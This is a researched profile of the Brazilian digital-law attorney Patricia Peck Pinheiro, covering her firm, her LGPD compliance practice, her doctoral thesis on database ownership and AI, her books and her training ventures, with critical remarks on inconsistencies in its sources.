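# Patricia Peck Pinheiro: Brazilian digital-law attorney, author and educator

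## Who is Patricia Peck Pinheiro, and how did she build a digital-law practice?

Patricia Peck Pinheiro is a Brazilian lawyer in São Paulo who specialises in digital law (*direito digital*), the Brazilian term for legal work on technology across all branches of law. She finished her law degree at the University of São Paulo (USP) in 1998 and in 2004 opened her own firm, now called Peck Advogados, which she still leads. She also wrote the textbook *Direito Digital* and founded the Instituto iStart, which teaches digital ethics. In 2018 she earned a doctorate at USP with a thesis on intellectual property and artificial intelligence. Her name often appears in official documents as Patricia Peck Garrido Pinheiro.

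### Digital law and the data protection statute

Digital law is more a way of grouping legal work than a separate body of rules. The firm describes it as an interdisciplinary area that runs through all the others, in text it supplied for *Peck Advogados*, its 2025 entry in the Chambers directory of ranked lawyers. Its earliest examples are a privacy policy for an online shop and a code of conduct for retail employees on Orkut, a social network of the time, which the firm says it wrote in 2004 and 2005. The first concerns a shop's dealings with its customers and the second an employer's dealings with its staff, so a traditional lawyer might have sent them to different departments. Large general firms use the label in much the same way. Machado Meyer's practice page, *Digital Law*, covers cyber risk, data protection, regulatory compliance, blockchain and AI.

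The field today centres on the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018). It regulates how organisations handle information about identified or identifiable people, including how they collect, store, use, share and delete it, as Barboza explained to colleagues at the regional electoral court of Ceará in *Comunicação Interna No 36/2020* (2020). Peck Pinheiro set out the law's main principles for Rio de Janeiro's city government in a slide deck, *Cultura de Proteção de Dados Pessoais no Setor Público* (2022). An organisation must have a specific, legitimate purpose for using personal data and must tell the person what it is. It may not later use the data for anything that conflicts with that purpose, and it may handle only the minimum the purpose requires. She also stressed transparency, security and non-discrimination, and reminded the officials that protecting personal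 data does not mean forbidding its use.

The LGPD took effect in stages, according to the FAQ on gov.br from the ANPD, the national authority that enforces it. The articles creating the ANPD took effect on 28 December 2018, most of the others on 18 September 2020, and the penalties on 1 August 2021. The ANPD had no directors for almost two years, until Brazil's president named the first ones on 15 October 2020, as Palhares and Guedes (2020) reported in *Diretores da ANPD são nomeados*. By then Peck Pinheiro had run her practice for about sixteen years. The LGPD enlarged the market for her work, but she had to build the firm on other areas of law.

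### Training

Most of the public information about her education comes from her CV on Lattes, Brazil's national research platform, where people write their own entries. The electoral court has a copy in its files because Barboza asked it in October 2020 to hire a company to teach its staff the LGPD. The copy shows what Peck Pinheiro stated about herself as of 7 May 2020, when she had last updated the CV, but its presence in the files doesn't mean the court checked it.

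In her Lattes CV, she dates her law degree at USP to 1994–1998. She describes herself as a programmer since the age of 13, self-taught in Basic, Cobol, C++ and HTML. *Foto e minicurrículo de Patricia Peck*, a short biography on the website of the state IT company Serpro, makes the same claim in nearly the same words. Both texts probably go back to her, in which case the biography adds no independent support.

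There is little information about the years between her degree and her firm. She lists a partnership from 2001 in Intelligence Consultoria, a risk management and innovation consultancy, and a 2003 book chapter whose title translates as "Digital Law: When society changes, the law must also change". Her later short courses lean towards security, with 40 hours on intelligence and counter-intelligence at the Brazilian Army's intelligence school in 2009 and 24 hours on corporate risk at Fundação Dom Cabral in 2010. In 2019 she completed a 90-hour US State Department visitor programme.

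### The firm from 2004 to 2026

The title of that 2003 chapter resembles the firm's account of its founding. In the 2025 Chambers profile, the firm traces its origin to one of Brazil's first books on digital law, in which Peck Pinheiro anticipated a new area of practice driven by technology, reasoning that the law would change as society did. She opened the firm in 2004 as Patricia Peck Pinheiro Advogados, with what she says was a team of 25.

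She had competitors from the start. Opice Blum, another specialist firm, gives its founding year as 1997 in *Who we are* and also calls itself a pioneer. If that date is right, Peck Advogados can claim to have been early, but not the first firm in the field.

The firm later shortened its name to Peck Advogados. Both names appear in *Patricia Peck Pinheiro Advogados joins IR*, a notice from IR Global, an international network of advisory firms, welcoming the firm as its Brazilian member for data privacy and security. The notice is undated, but its reference to "over thirteen years" since 2004 suggests about 2017. It lists five main partners besides the founder: Leandro Bissoli, Sandra Tomazi, Marcio Chaves, Caroline Teófilo and Marcelo Crespo.

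According to the Lattes CV, Peck Advogados later merged with another firm, Pires & Gonçalves, to form PG Advogados. Peck Pinheiro dates her position there, as partner and head of digital law, from 2018, but gives no separate date for the merger. The founder of a small specialist firm now ran one practice inside a much bigger one. Her professional address in the CV is PG Advogados' office in Barueri, outside São Paulo, but the CV still gives the old firm's web address, peckadvogados.com.br.

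By the end of 2021 she was working under her own name again. A slide deck for Brazil's Senate, *Vazamento de dados pessoais de mais de 220 milhões de brasileiros*, lists her as chief executive and founding partner of Peck Advogados. She consulted some of its sources on 14 December 2021 and wrote of January 2022 as still to come, so the deck dates from the second half of that December. She therefore returned to the Peck name between May 2020, when she last updated the CV, and December 2021. How this happened is unclear. The partners may have undone the merger, or Peck Pinheiro may have left with part of the digital-law team. The firm's own account doesn't settle the question, because it presents the two decades as one continuous history and omits PG Advogados.

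The partnership has changed since then. Rosana Pilon Muknicka joined as a partner for LGPD work in September 2022, according to a CV she signed in June 2023. In December 2024 Caroline Teófilo, one of the five partners in the IR Global notice, left with Letícia Málaga and Lorena Botelho for a competitor, which started its data protection practice when they arrived, according to the directory Legal 500's *Urbano Vitalino Advogados Associados*. Bissoli stayed. Legal 500's *Peck Advogados* describes a firm led by Peck Pinheiro, with support from Bissoli on technology and data protection and from Henrique Rocha on digital law. This commentary is undated, but it is the best available description of the leadership in 2026.

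### How big is it?

The published figures look inconsistent until one asks what each of them counts.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25 professionals | The founding team | Lattes CV |
| About 2017 | 30 professionals | The team just before the merger period | IR Global |
| About 2017 | Over 1,500 corporate clients | All clients since 2004, in Brazil and abroad | IR Global |
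| May 2020 | Over 150 professionals | PG Advogados, the merged firm | Lattes CV |
| 2026 | Over 500 corporate clients and about 550 projects | Two decades of work, in a text on data protection | Chambers |

The first two staff figures suggest that the firm hardly grew in thirteen years. The jump to 150 came with the merger, so it doesn't show how large the digital-law team was then or is now. The CV gives the staff as "25 at the start, over 150 today", which a reader could easily mistake for the growth of a single firm.

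The client numbers are harder to reconcile, because a running total cannot fall from 1,500 to 500. The smaller figure comes from the firm's text in the 2026 edition of Chambers' *Peck Advogados*. It follows a description of the data protection practice and appears in the same sentence as the 550 projects "in the area of privacy, information security and data protection". About 500 clients and 550 projects is close to one project per client, as one would expect if both numbers cover only compliance programmes. The larger figure would then include everyone who ever bought a contract review or a single legal opinion. Even so, 1,500 clients in thirteen years is a lot for some 30 people, at about 115 new clients a year. All of these numbers seem to come from Peck Pinheiro or her firm, and no outside body has audited them.

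The firm's current headcount is unknown. In the 2025 Chambers profile, the firm reported that 70% of its lawyers hold certifications in data protection, technology or AI, but it did not say how many lawyers that is.

### What the firm does

Compliance with the LGPD is the core of the practice. The firm tells Chambers that its lawyers first inventory the personal data a client holds and diagnose the client's current situation. They then write an action plan to close the gaps, prepare the necessary documents, and set up governance to keep the programme running after they leave.

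The firm sometimes keeps working for clients after a compliance project ends. Muknicka lists "DPO as a service" among the duties of the job. In this service, the firm acts as a client's data protection officer, the person who answers for data protection inside an organisation and deals with the public and the ANPD about it. Muknicka did this for clients after running their compliance projects. Researchers at the Chambers directory also mention data protection officers working for the firm's clients, so this is an unusual case where two separate accounts agree. The researchers name pharmaceuticals, banking and education as the sectors that hire the firm most often.

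Data breaches are a second line of work for Peck Pinheiro. In the Senate deck, she defines a breach as a security incident that compromises the confidentiality, availability or integrity of data for which an institution is responsible. This definition is broad enough to cover criminals locking a hospital out of its patient records, even if they never publish them, because the data is no longer available. The causes she lists are mostly mundane, such as weak passwords, former employees who take data with them, stolen equipment, messages sent to the wrong person and badly configured systems. The LGPD requires organisations to take technical and administrative measures against breaches and to repair the damage when they break the law. They must also notify the ANPD without unjustified delay if a breach is likely to put people's rights at risk, and she recommended doing so within two working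 days.

She told the senators that Brazil was so exposed because of late compliance with the LGPD and a federal cybersecurity policy that had been waiting for effective implementation since 2016. "We didn't do our homework", one slide reads in translation. She called for harsher penalties, a task force against organised digital crime and a public education campaign.

The sources give little detail about the firm's work on disputes. Legal 500 credits it with litigation connected to the LGPD and work on fake news, and Chambers mentions that Peck Pinheiro handles administrative matters, but neither describes a specific case. Contract work is better documented. Muknicka drafted and reviewed technology contracts and took part in due diligence (a buyer's investigation before committing to a purchase) on mergers and acquisitions of technology companies.

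Much of the rest consists of legal opinions on whether a client may lawfully do something new. Legal 500 mentions digital signatures, biometrics and risk assessments for product launches. The firm gave Chambers a dated list of opinions that it calls the first of their kind:

- digital signatures and the digitisation of engineering documents (2007)
- contract clauses for cloud services (2008)
- mobile banking (2010 to 2011)
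- biometric identification at cash machines, and promotions on WhatsApp and Instagram (2014 to 2016)
- drones in agribusiness (2017)
- facial recognition (2018)
- telemedicine platforms (2019)

The list is a believable and rather informative chronology of what worried Brazilian companies. Its claims to firsts are almost impossible to check, because an opinion of this kind normally stays between lawyer and client, and a rival could have written an earlier one without anybody knowing. The last entry also dates from the period when, according to her own CV, Peck Pinheiro was a partner at PG Advogados, so the firm is counting work from the merged years as its own.

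AI is the newest part of the practice. The firm offers to study the legal feasibility and risks of a client's AI project, protect the intellectual property in it, audit algorithms and chatbots, and check whether a system treats some groups worse than others without good reason (algorithmic bias). The 2025 and 2026 Chambers profiles list these services in identical wording and give no example of a finished audit, so they don't show how much of this work clients buy. The most concrete evidence of AI work is that by June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, Muknicka was writing company policies on how employees may use it.

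None of these accounts names a client or a court case. The directories print praise from unnamed clients, and the firm refers to its clients by sector or region. This is common for lawyers who mainly give advice, since privacy policies rarely carry their author's name and most legal opinions never reach a judge. The best-known incident linked to her name is the leak of data on more than 220 million Brazilians, the subject of the Senate deck. She discussed it there as a specialist while the ANPD was still investigating, with no indication that her firm acted for anyone involved.

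## What did her doctoral thesis argue about data and artificial intelligence?

In her doctoral thesis, *O direito internacional da propriedade intelectual aplicado à inteligência artificial*, Peck Pinheiro (2018) asked who may own, access and use digital databases, and who owns what machines learn from them. She worked on it at USP's law faculty from 2015 to 2018 under Maristela Basso, who teaches intellectual property and private international law (the rules that decide which country's courts and laws govern a cross-border dispute). Peck Pinheiro argued that nobody should own raw data, but that a company that invests in refining data should have a temporary property right in the result. She also argued that countries should agree the rules by treaty, because data crosses borders while national laws mostly apply only within one country.

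The thesis is less about AI than its title suggests, and only the last of its nine chapters is about AI itself. The German summary still has a different title, about intellectual property and privacy in databases in the age of the internet of things (everyday devices that collect data and exchange it online), so she probably started with databases and added AI later. The two subjects are related because machine learning software finds patterns in large collections of data.

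### Comparing three legal systems

She compared Brazil with the European Union and the United States, whose approaches to databases she considers almost opposite. Besides statutes and treaties, she analysed nine court cases and consulted specialists, because she found little recent literature. She was a visiting researcher at Columbia University in New York, hosted by Jane Ginsburg, and at the Max Planck institutes in Hamburg and Munich, hosted by Jürgen Basedow and Reto Hilty. Over four months she interviewed people at eight institutions, including these three. Another eight institutions answered a questionnaire, among them Stanford, Oxford, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency.

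Some respondents asked her not to quote them word for word, so she used their answers only in her general analysis and statistics. As a result, readers can't always trace an opinion to the person who held it.

In a February 2017 interview that she quotes, Basedow disagreed with the position she eventually took. He told her that copyright was poorly suited to information that machines collect about people's lives, because the law ties copyright to human dignity and an author cannot sell the moral rights in a work. "You have to invent a new type of right", he said. Early in the thesis, Peck Pinheiro leans toward his view and wonders whether databases should count as intellectual property at all. By the end, she keeps them within intellectual property law for practical reasons. An AI product already contains several things that this law can cover, such as a brand, an algorithm, an interface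 and trade secrets, so she prefers to extend the existing system rather than build another.

### Why raw data falls through

Copyright is the oldest protection for databases. The Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty from 1886, covers compilations such as encyclopaedias and anthologies if the choice and arrangement of the material amount to an intellectual creation. Copyright protects this structure but not the individual facts, so the publisher of an unusually arranged restaurant guide can object to someone copying the arrangement but not the phone numbers.

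In 1996, the European Union added a second protection through Directive 96/9, the *sui generis* ("of its own kind") database right. It protects the investment in a database even when the content is not original. A maker who shows a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of them. Dário Moura Vicente of the University of Lisbon told Peck Pinheiro that lawmakers created the right mainly because England and Ireland had no law of unfair competition, which already gave database makers elsewhere in Europe some defence against copying.

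She calls the EU's database right a palliative, weak from the start, and finds its requirement of substantial investment obscure. Countries adopted it in different forms, with Germany calling it protection for the database maker and the United Kingdom making it a property right. In 2004, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the right in cases about horse racing and football fixtures. The judges counted money spent on finding and gathering existing information but excluded money spent on creating information, so a football league could not count the cost of working out its own match calendar.

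Data that machines generate automatically usually fails both tests. A sensor that records an engine's temperature every second involves no creative choice, so copyright doesn't apply. The sui generis right requires a substantial investment, and after the 2004 rulings a court may treat a manufacturer's spending on sensors as spending on creating data, which doesn't count. Peck Pinheiro's conclusion mentions only the investment condition, but the rulings she discusses earlier widen the gap in protection. Trade secret law may help, but only if the company takes steps to keep the data confidential, which is awkward if it wants to sell the data.

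The United States has no sui generis right and relies on copyright, contracts and trade secrets. Peck Pinheiro writes that American copyright requires prior registration, which is wrong for modern works. Their protection begins once the author records the work, and registration matters mainly for enforcing it in court.

Her account of Brazilian database law is inconsistent. The country's copyright statute, Law 9.610 of 1998, gives the owner of a database exclusive rights over the expression of its structure, but not over the data. She explains this early on, but elsewhere writes as if Brazil also had a sui generis right, citing the same article of the statute. The article's wording favours her first reading.

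She found that, in practice, Brazilian judges have mostly applied unfair competition law. In a 2012 case, a court in Brasília ordered competitors of Webmotors, a car-sales site, to stop entering its customer records. Two years later, the São Paulo state court upheld a R$100,000 penalty against a man who had left one data company and become a partner in a rival, which then built its database from the first company's. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the court also awarded damages for infringement of the first company's software rights. In 2017 the same court rejected a tool seller's claim that a former employee had stolen its customer database, because the seller couldn't prove it. All three decisions depended on whether someone had behaved dishonestly, so they offer little guidance on whether a company owns its data.

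### Oxygen and drinking water

Peck Pinheiro compares raw data to oxygen and refined data to drinking water. In her view, letting a company own raw data would be like letting someone own the planet's oxygen supply. Refined data, like drinking water, needs somebody to collect, clean, improve and deliver it to a standard that makes it safe to use, and she thinks the law should protect whoever does this work.

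Her legal version of the analogy is a hybrid test. Courts would consider originality as well as the money and time that went into a database, and they would act against unfair competitors and users who exceed their licence. Suppose a company collects readings from thousands of tractors, removes the faulty readings and labels the rest so that software can predict breakdowns. If courts considered only originality, the company may get no protection, because the labels follow an obvious scheme. Under the hybrid test, the cleaning and labelling would count in its favour, but anyone else who could obtain the raw readings could still use them.

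It is hard to decide how much work turns data from oxygen into water, because her conclusion sets no threshold and most sensor readings have already gone through some filtering by the time anyone stores them. The test also brings back investment as a criterion, the part of the European right that she found obscure.

Water also differs from data in that only one person can drink a given glass of water, while any number of companies can use the same data at once. Peck Pinheiro acknowledges this, quoting the economist Joseph Stiglitz on how sharing knowledge takes nothing from the person who shares it. Since there is no shortage of data, her case for property has to rest on the need to reward investment.

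The analogy with water can equally support a right of access to data, since she describes access to water as a universal human right. She partly accepts this. In competition law, the essential-facilities doctrine sometimes requires a dominant company to let rivals use infrastructure they cannot do without, and she suggests that the same reasoning could require a large search engine to open its databases to competitors.

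She also wants countries to treat databases as "natural digital resources". The phrase is odd, because people build databases and she wants some of those people to own them, but it makes more sense as an argument for diplomacy. Countries already negotiate treaties about shared water and the ozone layer, and she hopes they will come to see databases as essential too. Her proposed treaty would cover the sustainability of a digital society, including energy supply, internet access and information security as well as ownership.

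### A treaty, or something short of one

The treaty is her first choice. A company in one country may store data in a second about users in a third, so several laws can apply to the same database, and they may contradict one another or be impossible to enforce. She names several bodies that could lead the work, including the Hague Conference on Private International Law and the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL.

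She didn't want Europe to set the rules for everyone else. In the earlier version of the thesis, she warned readers not to let the EU's joint action mislead them about the need for a worldwide forum. She softened this in the corrected version of 19 December 2018, calling the EU's digital initiatives successful but limited to one region.

A treaty would probably be hard to reach. WIPO proposed measures on databases in 1996, but they failed for lack of support from the countries involved. Peck Pinheiro concedes that a long debate would be needed and offers her other proposals as steps towards a treaty.

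One of these is soft law, meaning model rules, guidelines or standard clauses that are not legally binding the way a statute or treaty is. An international body would draft clauses for database contracts, borrowing from the EU's rules on unfair contract terms and from two sets of principles on cross-border intellectual property disputes, one of them by the American Law Institute. She calls the clauses mandatory, but as soft law they would bind only companies that put them in their contracts, unless a legislature or court adopted them.

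For disputes she recommends mediation and international arbitration, in which private adjudicators decide the case instead of a national court. Arbitration would suit a Brazilian software company and a German client who disagree about a contract, because neither would have to trust the other's courts. It would help much less if a stranger had copied a company's data, because both sides normally have to agree to arbitration.

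She thinks the quickest remedy is probably for companies to protect their data with technical controls and for the law to forbid others to break them, as American copyright law has done since 1998. But these controls work just as well on raw data, which she thinks nobody should own.

### Who owns what the software learns?

Peck Pinheiro also drafted a clause that companies could use immediately (page 216 of the earlier version, page 230 of the corrected one). It makes the supplier of an AI system the sole owner of everything the software learns, including the "learned knowledge base" produced by its predictions and inferences. It places the client's confidential information and the personal data of its staff, customers and users in a separate "primary" database, and states that the supplier's ownership does not violate any rights over that information.

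A supermarket chain, for example, might buy forecasting software and let it train on ten years of sales. The software would learn how a heatwave changes demand for beer in each kind of neighbourhood. Under the clause, the chain's sales records would stay in the primary database, but the supplier would own what the software learned and could use it to improve the forecasts it sells to a competing chain. If the supermarket changed supplier, it would have to train a new system from the beginning.

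There is a reasonable case for this rule, since a supplier with many clients may be unable to separate what its software learned from each of them, and a clear rule prevents later disputes. It also fits her wider view that what an AI system learns should be private property. She even worries that "exaggerated" privacy protection could reduce the value of that learning, although her own practice centres on data protection.

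But a page earlier she warns against leaving these questions to contracts. Many are standard forms that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. Companies that control data, she says, can exploit gaps in the law to impose unfair terms, or use proprietary formats and encryption to the same effect. Her model clause could easily become one of those unfair terms. It gives the client no licence to keep using what the software learned, no share of the proceeds and no protection against its use for a competitor.

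How serious this is depends on the client's bargaining power. A large bank negotiating with a small software company could have the clause removed, but a small shop signing up online could not. The last part of the clause is also ambiguous. It may be a promise by the supplier to respect the client's data, or an admission by the client that the supplier has done nothing wrong. A careful lawyer for the client would ask for the first meaning to be stated plainly.

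The clause is also hard to reconcile with the hybrid test. If investment earns protection, the supermarket has a claim too, because it paid to collect the ten years of sales data without which the software would have learned nothing. The test seems to favour shared rights, or at least a negotiated split, while the clause gives everything to one side. Peck Pinheiro proposes rules against abusive terms between providers and users of data, which could supply the missing limits, but she doesn't apply them to her own draft. Her firm now advises companies on protecting intellectual property in AI projects, and the clause reads more like advice to a supplier than a neutral model for both parties.

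### How long should protection last?

Peck Pinheiro wants protection for the shortest possible time, so that owners can recover their investment without restricting the free flow of data for long. She compares proposals of about 25 years in the United States, about 15 in the European Union and no more than 10 in the Nordic countries. She suggests a term close to that of a patent, because AI and the internet of things have industrial uses.

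In Brazil, as in most countries, a patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application. This is five years longer than the European term she cites and at least twice the Nordic one, her shortest option at 10 years or less, so her benchmark contradicts her aim. She may have considered 20 years short compared with copyright, which in Brazil generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, but she doesn't make that comparison.

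Patents also require disclosure, which her proposal does not. An inventor gets a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention, so others can study it at once and use it freely later. Under her proposal, the owner of a database could keep it secret for the whole 20 years, by which time much of the data might be worthless. The European term is 15 years, but a substantial new investment can start another 15. The owner of a constantly updated AI database might never lose protection, so a short term would do little good without a limit on renewals.

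### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has since moved towards a national AI law, Bill 2338/2023, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced and the Senate approved in December 2024. Vilela reported in the regional outlet BSB Capital that the bill sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans those in the highest, such as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025, according to its official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). That September a special committee of the Chamber was considering it, and the digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil submitted its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). On 26 May 2026 a commentary in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) still expected the bill to return to the Chamber's agenda,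 along with a government bill to create a national system for AI regulation and governance.

Peck Pinheiro took some part in the Senate's discussions. The agenda of its AI committee for 1 July 2024, *Pauta da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), lists her as a confirmed speaker by video link, representing the national cybersecurity committee. Another Senado Federal document lists her among AI specialists and officials, as president of the Instituto iStart. These listings show that the Senate sought her expertise, but they don't include her view of the bill, so it is unclear whether her position has changed since the thesis. In that 2018 work, she argued that national laws could not adequately settle who owns data that crosses borders. If she still thinks so, she would regard even a good Brazilian law as only a partial answer.

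## What has she written and taught?

Peck Pinheiro's best-known book is *Direito Digital*, a general textbook on digital law published by Saraiva. Her Lattes CV lists the fifth edition (2013, 671 pages) and the sixth (2016, 781 pages), but not the first four. The first edition is probably older than her firm, because the firm traces its origin in its Chambers profile to an early book that is most likely *Direito Digital*.

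The sixth edition is 110 pages longer than the fifth. Brazil passed the Marco Civil da Internet, a statute on the rights and duties of internet users and providers, in 2014, between the two editions. The statute probably accounts for some of the added length, since Peck Pinheiro wrote a chapter for a collection about it that same year. The sixth edition was published two years before the LGPD, which she covered in a separate book.

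### Does digital law need its own branch?

Peck Pinheiro's main claim in the book is that digital law runs through every branch of law rather than forming a separate discipline. She built the firm on the same idea. Suppose a saleswoman copies her employer's customer list to her phone and takes it to a rival. Labour law determines whether the employer may dismiss her, contract law whether she broke a confidentiality clause, and criminal law whether she committed an offence. The LGPD adds duties towards the customers, because the copying may count as a data breach. A digital lawyer in Peck Pinheiro's sense handles all these questions together, mostly using rules from other branches of law.

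Judges decided most of the Brazilian database cases in her doctoral thesis under unfair competition law, which is much older than the internet.

She has sometimes used grander language, titling a 2012 book chapter "Digital Law as the Paradigm of a New Era" (in translation), which makes digital law sound more like a new discipline than a way of combining old ones.

Berni (2022) takes the opposite view in *Fundamentos para uma Autonomia Científica do Direito Digital no Ordenamento Jurídico Brasileiro*, a doctoral thesis at PUCRS, the Catholic university in Porto Alegre. Berni argues that digital law is now an autonomous branch of law because it has its own theory, statutes and principles. The statutes are the Marco Civil, the LGPD and the law on access to public information, with a future AI law to join them. The principles are accessibility, neutrality, security and transparency. Berni also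 thinks users of digital technology need special protection because they can't fully see how a system handles their data, which puts them on unequal terms with its owner.

Some of this evidence is weak. The access to information law covers paper files as well as digital ones, so it does little to support a branch of law about technology. Consumer law already protects people who deal with a stronger and better-informed party. But consumer law is also a good precedent for Berni, because it borrowed heavily from contract law and still became its own subject. Digital law could likewise borrow from every branch, as Peck Pinheiro describes, and still be autonomous.

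The choice matters most when no existing rule fits. Berni's examples include whether a robot running AI software could have legal personality, and how the law should treat a person with digital devices built into the body. Under Peck Pinheiro's view, a judge would look for the nearest rule in an established branch of law, while under Berni's the judge could also reason from principles specific to digital law. The two approaches would probably lead to the same result in everyday disputes such as the stolen customer list.

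### A commentary for people in a hurry

Peck Pinheiro published the first edition of her LGPD commentary, *Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, in 2018, the year the law passed. The book grew from 112 pages in that edition to 152 in the second (2020) and 176 in the third (2021).

The second and third editions follow the same plan. Ten short chapters introduce the law, covering its principles, its penalties and the ANPD, and comparing it with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The tenth is a checklist for organisations that need to comply. Peck Pinheiro then goes through the law article by article. In the second edition, this commentary covers 79 articles in 78 pages, with about two pages on Article 14, which concerns the data of children and adolescents. A lawyer with a difficult case would need a longer commentary, but a manager could read the introductory chapters in an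 afternoon.

The third edition shows where she thought readers needed more help. The checklist grew from 6 pages to 14 and the chapter on the ANPD from 8 to 14, while the article-by-article commentary grew by only two pages. The publisher closed the text of the second edition on 11 February 2020 and the third on 28 February 2021. Between those dates, most of the law took effect and the ANPD got its first directors. Companies now had to comply with the LGPD, so it made sense to expand the practical chapters.

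The catalogue entries printed in the two editions also offer some evidence on whether digital law is a subject of its own. In 2020 a librarian filed the book under privacy, fundamental rights and data protection. In 2021 another librarian filed it under law, digital law and the LGPD, with a classification number that combines law and computing. The book's subject had hardly changed, so the difference probably reflects the cataloguers more than the text, but at least one of them considered digital law a natural heading for the book.

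The library of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, has all three editions of the book. This is much weaker evidence of influence than a citation in a judgment.

### Books written with colleagues

Peck Pinheiro co-wrote many of her other books, often with lawyers from her own firm. The clearest example is *Direito Digital Aplicado* ("Applied Digital Law"), whose three volumes had ten authors in 2012, eleven in 2016 and six in 2018. Her five co-authors on the 2018 volume appear to be the five main partners IR Global named when the firm joined its network. As is common in commercial law, these books gave younger lawyers a publication and the firm something to show clients.

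She also wrote the 206-page Brazil volume of the *International Encyclopaedia of Laws: Cyber Law* with ten co-authors, which the Dutch publisher Kluwer Law International published in 2019. She worked with four others on a 606-page computer forensics treatise, published in 2016, about how investigators find and preserve digital evidence. She wrote a 58-page guide to digital law in daily life with Cristina Sleiman, who later became her partner in a training company.

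Her most recent book in these sources, published in November 2022, covers information security and electronic payments. In its announcement, *Cibersegurança e privacidade* (2022), the publisher InterSaberes recommends the 324-page book to students and professionals in law, technology and information. The second chapter covers types of attack and the defences against them, the third compares trends in cybercrime legislation around the world, and another covers Brazilian law. The book also discusses Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, along with banking apps, QR codes and payment links.

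According to the announcement, early attackers mostly wanted to cause chaos, while today's are organised and want money. Peck Pinheiro advises users to learn about security and privacy, and she considers children, older people and people with disabilities the most vulnerable. Her advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the responsibility with the people least able to protect themselves. A bank can block a suspicious transfer more reliably than an elderly customer can recognise a fake payment link.

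Sources give different totals for the number of books she has written. The author's note to the 2018 commentary gives 20, and her CV of May 2020 gives 25. A 2022 InterSaberes page calls her the author of 35 earlier titles, but the biography on the same page says she has written or co-written 38 books. The CV's own list has 18 entries, or 15 titles when repeat editions are combined. Some of the higher totals may include chapters in other people's books, of which she lists nine separately.

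She also writes for the press. Her CV lists seven articles dated between 31 October 2019 and 1 April 2020, on subjects such as 5G security, the effect of the LGPD on human resources departments, and cyber risks during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one, she asked whether lawmakers should let the LGPD take effect or postpone it.

### Teaching people who are not lawyers

Most of the audiences Peck Pinheiro lists are not law students. This fits her view that digital law affects every kind of work, which would mean that managers, soldiers and university staff need to know some of it too.

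Her main postgraduate teaching was at FIA, a São Paulo business school with links to USP. She says it began in 2014 and describes herself as coordinator of a programme in innovation management and digital law. By November 2022, her InterSaberes biography described her as a professor of digital law at ESPM, a school known mainly for marketing and communication, and no longer mentioned FIA. She may have left FIA for ESPM, or chosen to name only the newer post.

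She says she has taught cybersecurity as a guest at the Brazilian Army's intelligence school since 2005. She took her own course there only in 2009, but her account is plausible because a guest could know a great deal about computer crime without training in intelligence work.

Her classes for law faculties were abroad. In 2017, when she also did research at Columbia and the Max Planck institutes, she taught digital contracts at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, and digital law and cybersecurity at Universidad Central de Chile. The Lattes form lists both under "visiting professor", which can suggest a longer appointment, but in her own summary she describes them as invitations to give a class.

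On 6 March 2013, Peck Pinheiro gave a training talk on copyright and image rights at São Paulo State University (UNESP). Her slides, *Direito Digital* (2013), group clear rules, transparency and education, and present technological change as a challenge to an organisation's culture. She made a similar case in 2022, when she taught Rio de Janeiro's officials that the LGPD was a matter of culture as well as compliance.

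By September 2026, the online-course marketplace Udemy had counted 3,146 learners and 1,704 reviews on her profile. These are among the few figures on her teaching that she didn't supply herself. Her description there is badly out of date and still lists her as a doctoral candidate.

Her CV doesn't make clear how much time she spent on any of this. She lists 40 hours each for the law firm, her training company and her digital-ethics institute, all as current positions. If these are weekly hours, they total 120, not counting any university teaching.

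### Training companies and courts

Peck Pinheiro set up her training business in 2010 as Patricia Peck Pinheiro Treinamentos. It later merged with Sleiman's company, Cristina Sleiman Educacional, to form Peck Sleiman Edu. The merger probably happened between 2015 and 2018, because a 2015 booklet uses the old name and the author's note in the first LGPD commentary uses the new one. She says that companies increasingly wanted information security campaigns and staff training, and that the merged business responded with more than 45 programmes for 36 market segments. It offered ordinary courses, distance learning and games, with material in Spanish and English for clients abroad.

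The training business complements her law firm. A client could buy a security policy from the firm, then buy training from the business to help employees understand and follow it.

In the Ceará electoral court's file, this kind of work begins with a request dated 15 October 2020, less than a month after most of the LGPD took effect. Barboza, head of the court's section for personnel rules, asked the training section to hire a company to teach staff about the law. Her reasons were that parts of the LGPD apply specifically to public bodies and that the court, given the nature of its work, had to adapt its services, routines and protocols to them. Brazil's electoral courts keep the voter roll, which contains a very large amount of personal data. Barboza wanted the classes to take place before the end of the year, with participants to be chosen later.

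Her request doesn't name a supplier, but the court apparently had one in mind. Staff printed Peck Pinheiro's 52-page CV at 16:33 that afternoon, and Barboza signed the request at 16:42. Brazilian procurement law at the time allowed public bodies to hire recognised specialists for staff training without a competitive tender. This may explain why the CV was in the file so early, since a court would need evidence of the specialist's reputation to use the exception. The timing shows that the court was considering her, but not that it hired her.

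### Instituto iStart and safer families

Peck Pinheiro also founded the Instituto iStart in 2010. Its full name, Instituto Internet no Estado da Arte, means roughly "State-of-the-Art Internet Institute". Its main project is the movement Família mais Segura na Internet ("Safer Family on the Internet"), which she describes as social responsibility work in digital education.

The introduction to the movement's guidance booklet (I-Start, 2015) gives the movement's mission as forming "digitally correct users" through training and awareness material, and calls for the ethical, safe and legal use of technology. These aims cover different problems. A child who gives a home address to a stranger has a safety problem, while one who humiliates a classmate in a group chat has done something unethical and possibly illegal. Many internet safety campaigns treat children mainly as possible victims, but the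 phrase "digitally correct users" implies that they are also responsible for how they behave.

The institute was closely connected to her businesses. I-Start describes the movement as an initiative of the institute and the training company, based on an idea from the law firm and paid for by several corporate sponsors. Sponsorship can provide booklets to families who wouldn't buy them, and it also puts a law firm's name in front of schools and parents. Both effects make the charitable work harder to separate from the marketing, though they don't make the booklet's advice worse.

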